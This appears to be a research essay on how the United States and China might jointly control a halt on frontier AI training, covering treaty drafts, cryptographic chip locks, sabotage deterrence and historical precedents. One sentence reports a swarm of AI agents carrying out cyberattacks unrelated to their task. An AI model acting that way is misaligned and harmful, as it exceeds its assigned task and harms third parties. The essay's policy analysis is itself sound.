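A fixed time limit is easier to verify than preparedness, and governments have used expiry dates for decades. But the date has no connection with the danger. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final years preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to focus their efforts.

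Finke proposes combining several of these. The agreement runs for five years, during which the signatories set up an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing it. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties accept them, the agreement moves to its next phase, in which the organisation determines whether the conditions have been met. If the parties can't agree on conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state may also leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

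The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its signatories weren't yet sure which measures they needed, so they committed to research and left binding cuts for later. Finke reverses this order, on the grounds that AI moves too fast for restrictions to wait. States would adopt the restrictions first and settle the terms of release later.

The expiry date gives the side that wants to resume training an advantage it lacks under MIRI's draft. Suppose Washington wants to resume and Beijing wants strict safety conditions. MIRI's halt has no end date, so Beijing can hold out for those conditions. Finke's cap ends after five years unless the parties agree to keep it, so Washington can wait, and Beijing might accept weak conditions as better than none. The same pressure would fall on Washington if Beijing were the one in a hurry. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions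 so that they end up neither too lax nor too strict, but an expiry date makes lax conditions more likely.

The design also changes what the governments consent to. Under MIRI's draft they approve higher limits and particular runs, whereas Finke would have them approve the test, perhaps years before anyone knows which company will pass it first. After that, a government that disliked the outcome couldn't block a higher limit over an unrelated matter such as a tariff dispute. It would have to dispute the organisation's finding or leave. Much would depend on who could appoint and dismiss the organisation's members, which Finke doesn't specify.

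Unanimous agreement among the signatories may be unrealistic. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 parties. Even if each had a 98% chance of accepting a given set of conditions, independently of the others, all of them would accept only about half the time. Finke therefore suggests that the treaty could instead name a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to reach the next phase. He doesn't say which states he has in mind. If they were the United States and China, this would be a two-key rule, and the chance of agreement under the same assumptions would be 96%. The two countries would have to agree on the conditions for resumption, which the organisation would then apply.

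### Putting the keys into the chips

Finke's agreement, like MIRI's draft, relies on people to enforce a government's refusal. He also mentions a more favourable case in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key (Aarne and Petrie 2025; Scher and Thiergart 2025). AI chips would then have physical locks, as the Thor missiles did.

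The keys in this case are large numbers. In a digital signature scheme, each government has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. The government signs a document with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine. If someone changes even one digit of the document, the check fails. Phones use the same mathematics to reject software updates that the manufacturer hasn't signed.

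For AI chips, the procedure could go roughly like this:

1. The factory builds the US and Chinese public keys into each chip, together with a circuit that blocks large jobs unless the chip has a valid licence.
2. A developer that wants to train a model draws up a licence. It identifies the chips, the maximum number of FLOP and an expiry date. It also includes a fingerprint of the training code, a short number that changes if anyone edits the code.
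3. Each government examines the request and, if it approves, signs the licence with its private key.
4. The chip checks both signatures, and checks that nobody has already used the licence. If everything matches, the job starts.
5. The chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit or the licence expires.

The job doesn't start if either government's signature is missing, whether that government refused, lost the paperwork or never answered. Hardware of this kind would therefore remove the ambiguity in MIRI's draft about what a government's silence means.

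The "large jobs" in step 1 are hard to identify because a single chip can't detect whether its arithmetic is for a weather forecast or part of a frontier training run. Designers would probably have to restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed without a licence, because frontier training needs thousands of chips in constant contact. Some scientific computing does too, so it would also have to wait for signatures from the US and Chinese governments.

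Short licences would let a government change its mind during a run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 5,000 H100-class chips, which MIRI's draft would forbid, takes about 23 days. A single licence for 2 × 10²¹ operations per chip could cover all of it. If the governments issued week-long licences instead, the developer would need four, and either government could end the run by not signing the next one. MIRI's draft relies on an order from the Technical Body to stop a run, and the developer's own government might veto that order.

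Under a treaty clause, inspectors detect a forbidden run and report it, and governments then decide what to do. The lock would block the run before it began. It would also bind the governments themselves, because Congress could repeal the law that put a treaty into effect but couldn't produce the Chinese cryptographic signature needed to open the lock.

The lock can't detect whether a run is safe, and it has no effect on chips made without it. A country with its own chip factories could produce chips without the lock, which is why Plan A would place foreign auditors in the factories. The technology also doesn't determine who should hold a key. The same circuit could require two signatures out of two, two out of three, or ten out of fifteen. With a two-out-of-two lock, a war, a coup or a botched backup that destroyed one private key could leave every locked chip in the world unable to run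 large jobs. Spare keys would reduce that risk but increase the risk of theft.

Plan A includes a cruder version. Forethought explains that American chips would need a regular encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The chip's owner already decides what to run, so the foreign message acts as a second key. But without the message, the chip would stop entirely. To stop one training run, China would have to shut down American chips that might also be answering customers' questions or running factories, and the United States could retaliate in kind. A government could use a lock on individual jobs with almost no repercussions. This would let it block a moderately risky run without an economic war, but would also tempt it to withhold its signature because of a tariff dispute, which Kokotajlo is trying to prevent.

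### How close the technology is

The monitoring equipment is closer to being ready than the locks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes requires purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, where computers can examine evidence without exposing private data.

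*Introducing Plan A* estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology is one to two years away. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have the new system running in six to eighteen months. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars, and would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If governments wanted to begin sooner, inspectors could visit existing data centres and check manually that the chips were off. This would need no new technology, but the companies would lose the income from those chips in the meantime.

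None of these estimates is for a chip that won't run without a rival's signature. Such a lock has to withstand an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and a state's resources to attack it. If somebody cuts off a monitoring device, its signal stops and inspectors can investigate, but a disabled lock might look normal until its owner ran the chip despite the rival's refusal. Forethought raises this possibility, and adds that a government could set millions of expert-level AI systems to searching for flaws. Kokotajlo shares enough of this worry to want a physical backup. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China would build its own in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

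Existing chips are a further problem because they lack such locks. Plan A would fit existing data centres with equipment that lets them serve customers but prevents large training runs, and would move training to new data centres. Until the new centres were ready, enforcement would in practice depend on inspectors rather than hardware.

### Four designs compared

| Design | Who consents | To what | If they disagree |
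| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, plus any later Council members | Changes to the limits and the treaty; US and Chinese inspectors also approve mid-sized runs | The halt continues, though silence may not block every change |
| Plan A | Each government for its own companies; the two raise the ceiling together | What their companies may train and which methods to ban | Training continues unless the objector's pressure succeeds |
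| Finke's five-year agreement | All signatories, or a named subset | The conditions for raising the limit | The cap ends after five years, or after seven with an extension |
| Hardware keys | Every government whose signature the chip requires | Each large job, or each period of operation | The chips don't run the job |

Hardware keys could enforce any of the other three, but the lock and the agreement would need the same default for when the parties fail to agree. If states enforced Finke's five-year agreement with chips that need both signatures, and then failed to agree on anything, the cap would lapse and training would become legal, but the chips would still be locked. Either government could then prolong the halt by doing nothing, even though the agreement didn't give it that power.

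Hardware locks are much better suited to a halt that continues by default than to one that expires. If the locks were built to open automatically after five years and the parties later agreed on a two-year extension, someone would have to send the extension to every chip, and an owner who wanted to resume training could disconnect the chips before the message arrived. By contrast, an owner gains nothing by disconnecting a chip that needs permission to run. The two governments could still build in an expiry date by signing a release in advance and leaving it with a third party, to be published only if the agreement lapsed. Both would have to trust the third party not to publish it early.

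## The case for keeping the decision in national hands

Under a two-key rule, a laboratory in San Francisco could not resume frontier training without Beijing's approval, even if every American official who had examined the project thought it safe. A laboratory in Hangzhou would likewise need Washington's approval. People in both countries, including some who want AI development to slow down, object to this and would rather leave the decision to each laboratory's own government.

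### What a Chinese veto could cost the United States

American critics worry most about losing their country's lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable AI for repression and military advantage. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and thinks tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 12–24 months.

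Developers in both countries would stop training frontier models during a halt, so the United States would keep its lead at first. But it could no longer extend that lead, and Chinese companies might close some of the gap by learning American methods. If the United States later decided that the next generation of models was safe, it would still need consent from China, which would have the most to gain from a delay.

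House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel with Beijing, wanted AI companies to answer for what they build but also stressed that staying ahead was important.

Anthropic also treats the US lead in AI as a bargaining asset. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects those talks to go best while the United States has a large advantage. By that reasoning, Washington should widen its lead before it negotiates, and requiring Chinese consent to resume training would give China a veto too early.

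Supporters of joint control can answer that the veto also protects the American lead. Chinese developers couldn't train above the limit without American consent, so they couldn't overtake the United States during the halt unless they cheated. Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports this answer. The company reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to distrust Chinese developers, but also to want a veto over what they train, which Washington would not have under national control.

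The argument for widening the lead first also depends on the decisive period being short. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter's reply to the paper, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026–2027, and asks why the date has moved to 2028. This challenge is weaker now that AI does much of the work of building its successors, because that makes a short decisive period more plausible.

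### Selling a signature

Beijing might also use its veto to get something unrelated to safety. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) urges Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also considers a grand bargain to end US–China AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

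The worry comes from the Geneva talks in 2024. By his account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

A two-key rule could revive that demand whenever a laboratory wanted to resume training. Suppose each month of delay costs the American side $4 billion. Beijing could ask for chips or tariff cuts worth up to $4 billion in exchange for approving the run a month sooner, and Washington would lose nothing by agreeing, even though the deal would not make the run any safer.

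Each government could put pressure on the other, because Chinese developers would also need Washington's approval, and the government in the greater hurry would concede more. A halt would also lower the security risk of selling chips to China, because monitoring like that in MIRI's draft would stop their owners from secretly using them for forbidden training. But this depends on the monitoring working, and the chips would still be in China if the agreement collapsed.

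Singer does favour narrower cooperation, in which the two governments would compare methods of testing for extreme risks. He thinks the prospects for this have improved since 2024 because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's.

Even in those talks, Singer would keep some things secret, such as how testers try to make models disclose sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that goes into a model. These secrets are harder to keep if China has to approve particular training runs, because a Chinese official can't responsibly judge an American project without knowing a good deal about it. MIRI's draft would let Chinese inspectors examine the training code. Equipment that checks evidence without exposing private data could reduce the problem, though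 an inspector who found something worrying would still want to see more.

### Who answers for a refusal

Anthropic argues that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with elected governments. If an American agency wrongly blocked a training run, the company could go to court, Congress could change the law, and voters could eventually remove the people in charge. They would have none of these remedies if a Chinese official blocked it.

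A wrong refusal could do much more harm than reducing a company's profits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. If Beijing held up a safe and useful model for two years, some of those harmed would be American patients with no influence over the decision.

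Defenders of the rule can point out that an elected American government would have accepted it and, under MIRI's draft, could withdraw on twelve months' notice. The veto would also only let Beijing stop an American company from training a model, not order it to train one.

Supporters of joint consent have a stronger reply where the danger crosses borders. Singer notes that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A resident of Shenzhen can't vote in American elections, so national control exposes her to the decisions of a government that doesn't answer to her. Accountability to American voters is a good argument against a Chinese veto over a medical model whose risks are mostly domestic, but it is much weaker when a mistake could kill people in both countries.

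### Amodei's plan: one government with the power to block

Amodei offers a way to slow down without giving China a veto. His September essay proposed "pacing", which means giving developers enough time to make each model safe without halting training. He proposed this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

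The follow-up, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check that the company's safeguards worked as described.

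The government could block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. As outlined, a training run could go ahead without approval unless officials blocked it.

The legislation would also slow the use of AI to improve AI. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Until then, the company's AI researchers would have to keep working with the old model. The waiting period would not by itself prevent the company from selling the new model to customers.

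Anthropic has promised to try a shorter wait of 14 days. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, modelled how far each waiting period would postpone two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

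These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while continuing other research. In the group's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

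### What the two essays say about China

In September, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next 3–5 years. But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

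Amodei still holds both parts of that position in the November essay. He wants Washington to pursue safety coordination with Beijing while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the incident channel. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

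In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to the objection that any American slowdown helps China. He argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills on chip controls to help hold China back.

The plan therefore uses the American lead to buy time for safety work. If T is the extra time that work needs and L is the lead, the United States can slow down without falling behind as long as

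T ≤ L

Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A US lead of 12–24 months would roughly cover that delay. With an eight-month lead, a one-year delay would leave the United States four months behind China, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.

Lifland disagrees about T. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research. No plausible American lead is that long, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or MIRI's. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as the United States needed to go to avoid losing.

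This disagreement is as much about how hard alignment is as it is about China. Someone who expects alignment to be solved within two years can reasonably prefer Amodei's plan, but someone who expects it to take twenty needs other countries to stop too. Lifland supports much of the domestic plan, including the risk assessments, outside testing and the government's power to block training. The US government would also need that power under a two-key rule, because otherwise American companies could legally ignore its refusal to consent.

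David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, objects even to requiring US consent. In September, before Amodei had outlined the legislation, Sacks argued that product liability, not a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

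Liability makes companies pay for harm their products cause, which gives them a reason to be careful without an official having to judge each model. But the payment comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. For a disaster that bankrupted the developer or killed the people who might sue, the threat of damages would be too small to make the developer careful enough. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation. Sacks's position leaves the decision to resume with companies, so it is an argument against both Amodei's plan and a two-key rule.

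### Why a freeze could look one-sided from Beijing

Chinese critics, by contrast, fear that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert whom Qi interviewed, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He didn't expect American companies themselves to slow down.

In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found Amodei's position contradictory because it asks for Chinese cooperation while seeking to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. In the same report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance also saw a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and would gain if Washington cut their developers off from American technology.

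That motive is real, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. The contradiction between seeking China's cooperation and restricting its AI development matters more. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety looks like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power needed for frontier AI.

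Chinese officials have been less specific. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reported. Stan writes that China's commerce ministry responded more harshly, calling the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", but ABC News reported that the ministry was replying to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, had similarly criticised Anthropic's May paper for advising Washington to slow China down instead of urging dialogue.

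A halt that left existing models in use would strengthen these complaints. Suppose the best American model is already on sale when the halt begins, and a Chinese company wants to train one as good. The Chinese company needs Washington's approval to do so, while the American company can keep selling its model without permission. Both governments have the same veto, but Washington can use it to keep China behind. Export controls would add to the imbalance by limiting the chips Chinese companies had for running their existing models.

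Some Chinese developers also dislike the thought of American companies controlling the best AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply to everyone. But *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) also quotes him as saying that he had to join the "arms race" because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down. A halt that bound everyone would remove that reason for continuing, but not his distrust of the companies that were ahead when it began.

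These critics were mostly responding to plans that keep export controls and give China no veto. A two-key rule would answer Ma's suspicion better than Amodei's plan does, because inspectors could check that American companies had stopped, and Washington couldn't let them restart without Beijing's consent. China might also fall further behind without a halt. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A freeze at today's gap could be better for China than a race if it expects that trend to continue, but looks much worse if it expects to catch up, as Ma suggests it is doing.

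The American and Chinese objections can't both be right about the same halt, because it couldn't both surrender the American lead and lock it in. Which country gained would depend on whether export controls stayed in place, how much American know-how reached China and how long the halt lasted. Negotiators could try to balance these factors, for instance by easing chip controls as monitoring improved. That would meet Lee's point, but it comes close to the exchange Singer wants Washington to refuse.

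### Sabotage as an unwritten veto

A rival could still influence a decision that stays in national hands. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the major powers can already threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

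Suppose the United States begins a project that could lead to superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control, China might face an opponent it could no longer resist. If it loses control, China might suffer along with everyone else. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project. Its spies could look for evidence of the project, and its hackers could then quietly corrupt the training run or disable the data centre's power supply. If that failed, China could threaten a physical attack. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project, and each government would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage or attack its project.

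The threat of attack on a rival's data centres works as an unwritten veto over the most dangerous training, without a treaty or inspectors from the other country. Hendrycks and his co-authors would make this arrangement more stable by having governments build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

The veto is much less dependable than a written one. In the earlier example from Plan A, a government used force once it put the risk above 5%, on the assumption that the attack would work. If the attack has only a probability q of stopping the project, the government acts when

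q × p × L > C

If an attack has an even chance of success, the risk of catastrophe needed to justify it doubles to 10%. A government that put the risk at 8% would use a veto under a treaty but wouldn't launch the attack. Developers could raise the threshold further by hiding their projects or spreading the work over many sites.

Advocates of national control can reply that an unreliable veto is better than a treaty nobody signs. Supporters of joint control can answer that intelligence agencies make mistakes. If Chinese intelligence mistook an ordinary training run for an attempt to build superintelligence, it could start a war over a project that an inspector would have quickly cleared.

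The theory is also awkward for people who reject a Chinese veto on principle. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, American laboratories already face one, and the people who would use it are not accountable to American voters and need not give reasons. If an American company resumed frontier training without interference, it would not know whether Beijing had accepted the risk or failed to notice the run.

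## The objection that two states would govern for everyone

About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China. A two-key rule would give all other countries (third states) no vote on whether frontier training resumed.

Other countries could suffer whether or not Washington and Beijing agreed to resume training. If they approved a training run and the developers lost control of the model, the damage would spread beyond the United States and China. If a quarrel over tariffs prolonged the halt by ten years, patients in Dhaka would wait for new medicines along with patients in Boston.

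Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries other than the US and China would have no vote on amendments either. Article I would let only members keep the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Scher and colleagues justify this as "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". A country such as Brazil would therefore have to join without a vote or give up those chips.

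The objection combines two grievances. Some governments fear catastrophe and want the power to block resumption, while others fear missing out and want the power to restart training. A veto provides only the power to block. Giving more countries a veto would make resumption less likely, so it might satisfy a government in New Zealand that is worried about catastrophe but make things worse for one in Bangladesh that is eager for training to resume.

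### China's complaint in 1963

China itself once made this objection, to the Partial Test Ban Treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded in July 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three governments had been testing for years and could continue underground, but China had not yet tested a bomb, and a first test is easier to carry out in the open air.

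On 31 July 1963, China proposed that the heads of government of all countries meet to discuss banning and destroying all nuclear weapons (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to each head of government two days later (Zhou, 1963, *Letter to All Government Heads*).

China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors met regularly in Warsaw. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports that at the 7 August meeting China's envoy, Wang Bingnan, called the treaty a fraud that let the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly while restricting other countries. He asked how a few nuclear powers could take it upon themselves to decide human destiny, and said that nobody could settle a major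 international question without China.

Wang's last two points are different arguments. An objection to a few powers ever deciding for everyone applies even if China is one of them, whereas an objection to China's absence could be met by including China. Wang seems to have held both views. At the same meeting, he gave the Americans a draft declaration in which Beijing and Washington would jointly propose a nuclear-free zone covering China, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, although neither the Soviet Union nor Japan was at the meeting. The declaration would only have been a proposal, though, and Beijing still wanted its world conference.

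In September, Zhou told a Kenyan delegation that the treaty would let the larger nuclear countries blackmail the smaller ones, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963). The Soviet government had already answered China's criticism by accusing its leaders of not caring how nuclear arms spread. It added that China was not ready to produce them in any quantity, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China’s Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. Fourteen months later, on 16 October 1964, China tested a nuclear bomb. In its statement that day, China again called the treaty "a big fraud" and said it would not have needed the bomb if the powers had agreed to a complete ban (translation at the Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964).

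Most governments saw the treaty differently. According to TIME's *The Nonsigners*, the State Department expected more than 100 to sign, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the result "a referendum on all continents". Such wide support is a fair answer to the charge that three powers had imposed the treaty. But it doesn't settle who may change a treaty afterwards, which is the main issue with a two-key rule.

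The test ban treaty gives all its members a say in amendments. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including the United States, Britain and Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's place. Each of the three can therefore block a change, but they can't make one without the support of other members. Although China denounced the test ban as a monopoly, it gives ordinary members more control than MIRI's treaty would. In January 1991 non-aligned members forced a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but it failed because the United States and Britain opposed the change.

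### France's complaint in 1973

Ten years after the test ban, an American ally raised the objection against the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 22 June 1973. They undertook to act so as to exclude nuclear war between their countries, or between either of them and any other country, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament. Under Article IV, if a dispute anywhere threatened to cause such a war, Washington and Moscow would immediately consult each other. Article V left each free to inform its allies and the United Nations, but didn't require either to consult them.

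French leaders feared a condominium, meaning joint rule by two powers over matters that affect others. Nixon had tried to reassure President Georges Pompidou three weeks before the signing. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), he promises to fight the idea of a US–Soviet condominium and explains that the Americans had reworked the Soviet proposal so that it would also restrain Moscow from starting a war against a US ally or any third country. But he also compares a safe world to a hand with five fingers (Europe, the United States, Russia, China and eventually Japan) and says that "the rest does not matter", so he seems not to have been troubled by rule by five powers.

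War broke out in the Middle East that October, and the United States put its forces on alert without warning its allies. Foreign Minister Michel Jobert complained about this in the French National Assembly on 12 November. He said the Americans had been absorbed in their difficult dialogue with Moscow, and that neither France nor Europe should accept being sacrificed to a balance they would have no say in.

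The US State Department's *Telegram 30644 From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* reports that Jobert also spoke of an "effective condominium" and of Europe as a "non-person". American diplomats in Paris thought he was promoting French leadership of Europe, and noted that France had earlier sought a privileged relationship with Moscow. They were probably right about his motive, but the alert he mentioned had still gone out without consultation.

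A two-key rule could produce a similar episode. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both reported something alarming, the two governments might agree on a new limit overnight and inform the French, Japanese and Indian governments the next morning. Few people would object to an emergency cut, but raising the limit this way would be much harder to defend.

### When a great power may claim a special role

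Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, asked when other states should tolerate this kind of privilege. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that to be a great power, a state must be strong and other states must recognise it as having special rights and duties. Great powers can manage world affairs only if a large enough share of states accepts this role.

Bull thought this acceptance depended on how the great powers behaved. They had to avoid causing conspicuous disorder, satisfy some demands for just change, and make room for rising secondary powers. They also had to avoid stating the full extent of their privileges, because other states insist on formal equality. In a 1980 essay, *The Great Irresponsibles?*, he doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union still deserved their special position.

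MIRI's draft does what Bull warned against by writing the privilege down and naming the two countries that hold it. By contrast, when Nixon and Pompidou discussed a directorate of four Western powers in 1973, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, suggested leaving it unannounced and reaching agreement in secret, informal talks. This might have caused less offence, but it would hardly have been fairer to excluded countries such as Italy. A written rule at least gives other states a text to cite if the US or China exceeds its powers. Bull's condition helps predict what other governments will tolerate, but what they are owed is a separate question.

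The founders of the United Nations faced the same choice on a larger scale. Morris's *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation* traces how American, British and Soviet planners gave up on a peace dictated by the great powers and settled on a system that gave lesser powers a stake. The five permanent members of the Security Council got their vetoes, but a resolution also needs nine votes out of fifteen, so any seven of the other ten members can block one by voting against it or abstaining, even if all five permanent members support it.

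### From a proposal to an accusation

"G2" began as a recommendation from the economist C. Fred Bergsten, who proposed in the mid-2000s that the United States and China settle their positions with each other before taking economic questions to larger bodies. In January 2009, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's former national security adviser, argued for a similar partnership across world affairs.

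China's premier, Wen Jiabao, rejected the idea in May 2009, saying it was groundless and wrong to think two countries could manage the world. Britain's foreign secretary, David Miliband, predicted that the United States and China would be the two powers that counted, and that Europe could be a third if it learned to speak with one voice. India was more irritated. When President Barack Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, declared in November 2009 that they would work together for peace in South Asia, India replied that it saw no role for a third country in its relations with Pakistan.

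Bergsten's version has worked at least once. In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets, and a year later nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement. The two largest emitters went first, but they set targets only for themselves, and the other governments negotiated the treaty. A two-key rule would also give the two powers the final decision on whether to resume training.

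President Trump revived the term on 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in Busan, by posting "THE G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" China's foreign ministry replied, without accepting the label, that the two countries could shoulder great-power responsibilities together and that China would keep working for an equal, multipolar world. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments instead used the phrase "constructive strategic stability", according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in US–China technology relations.

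One of those specialists, Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute, worried that Taiwan's fate was increasingly subject to negotiations that exclude it. Japan has had a milder version of this fear since 1971, when Nixon announced his trip to China with almost no notice to Tokyo. The fear returned in November 2025, when Xi raised Taiwan in a phone call with Trump, and Trump called Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi the next day. Takaichi had angered Beijing by saying that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

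At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Middle powers may already be losing their say over AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicted in 2025 that developers would keep their most advanced systems private and that other governments, including American allies, would find it harder to tell how close the leaders were to human-level AI. Those governments would then struggle to judge a decision to resume training, even if they were consulted.

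### Could Beijing sit on a council of two?

China's official position on AI is hard to reconcile with a council of two states. China declared in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its provisional seat, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. The organisation would help countries share the benefits of AI and coordinate their rules, but the proposal does not give it the power to decide who may train a frontier model.

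Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector could forbid a mid-sized training run in São Paulo. The Chinese government would have to explain to Brazil how this is consistent with Brazil's equal right to develop AI.

But China has become more comfortable with privileged groups since 1963, partly because it now belongs to several. It has a veto in the Security Council. In 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agree not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The draft published by its foreign ministry refers to the "primary responsibilities" of the Security Council's permanent members for peace.

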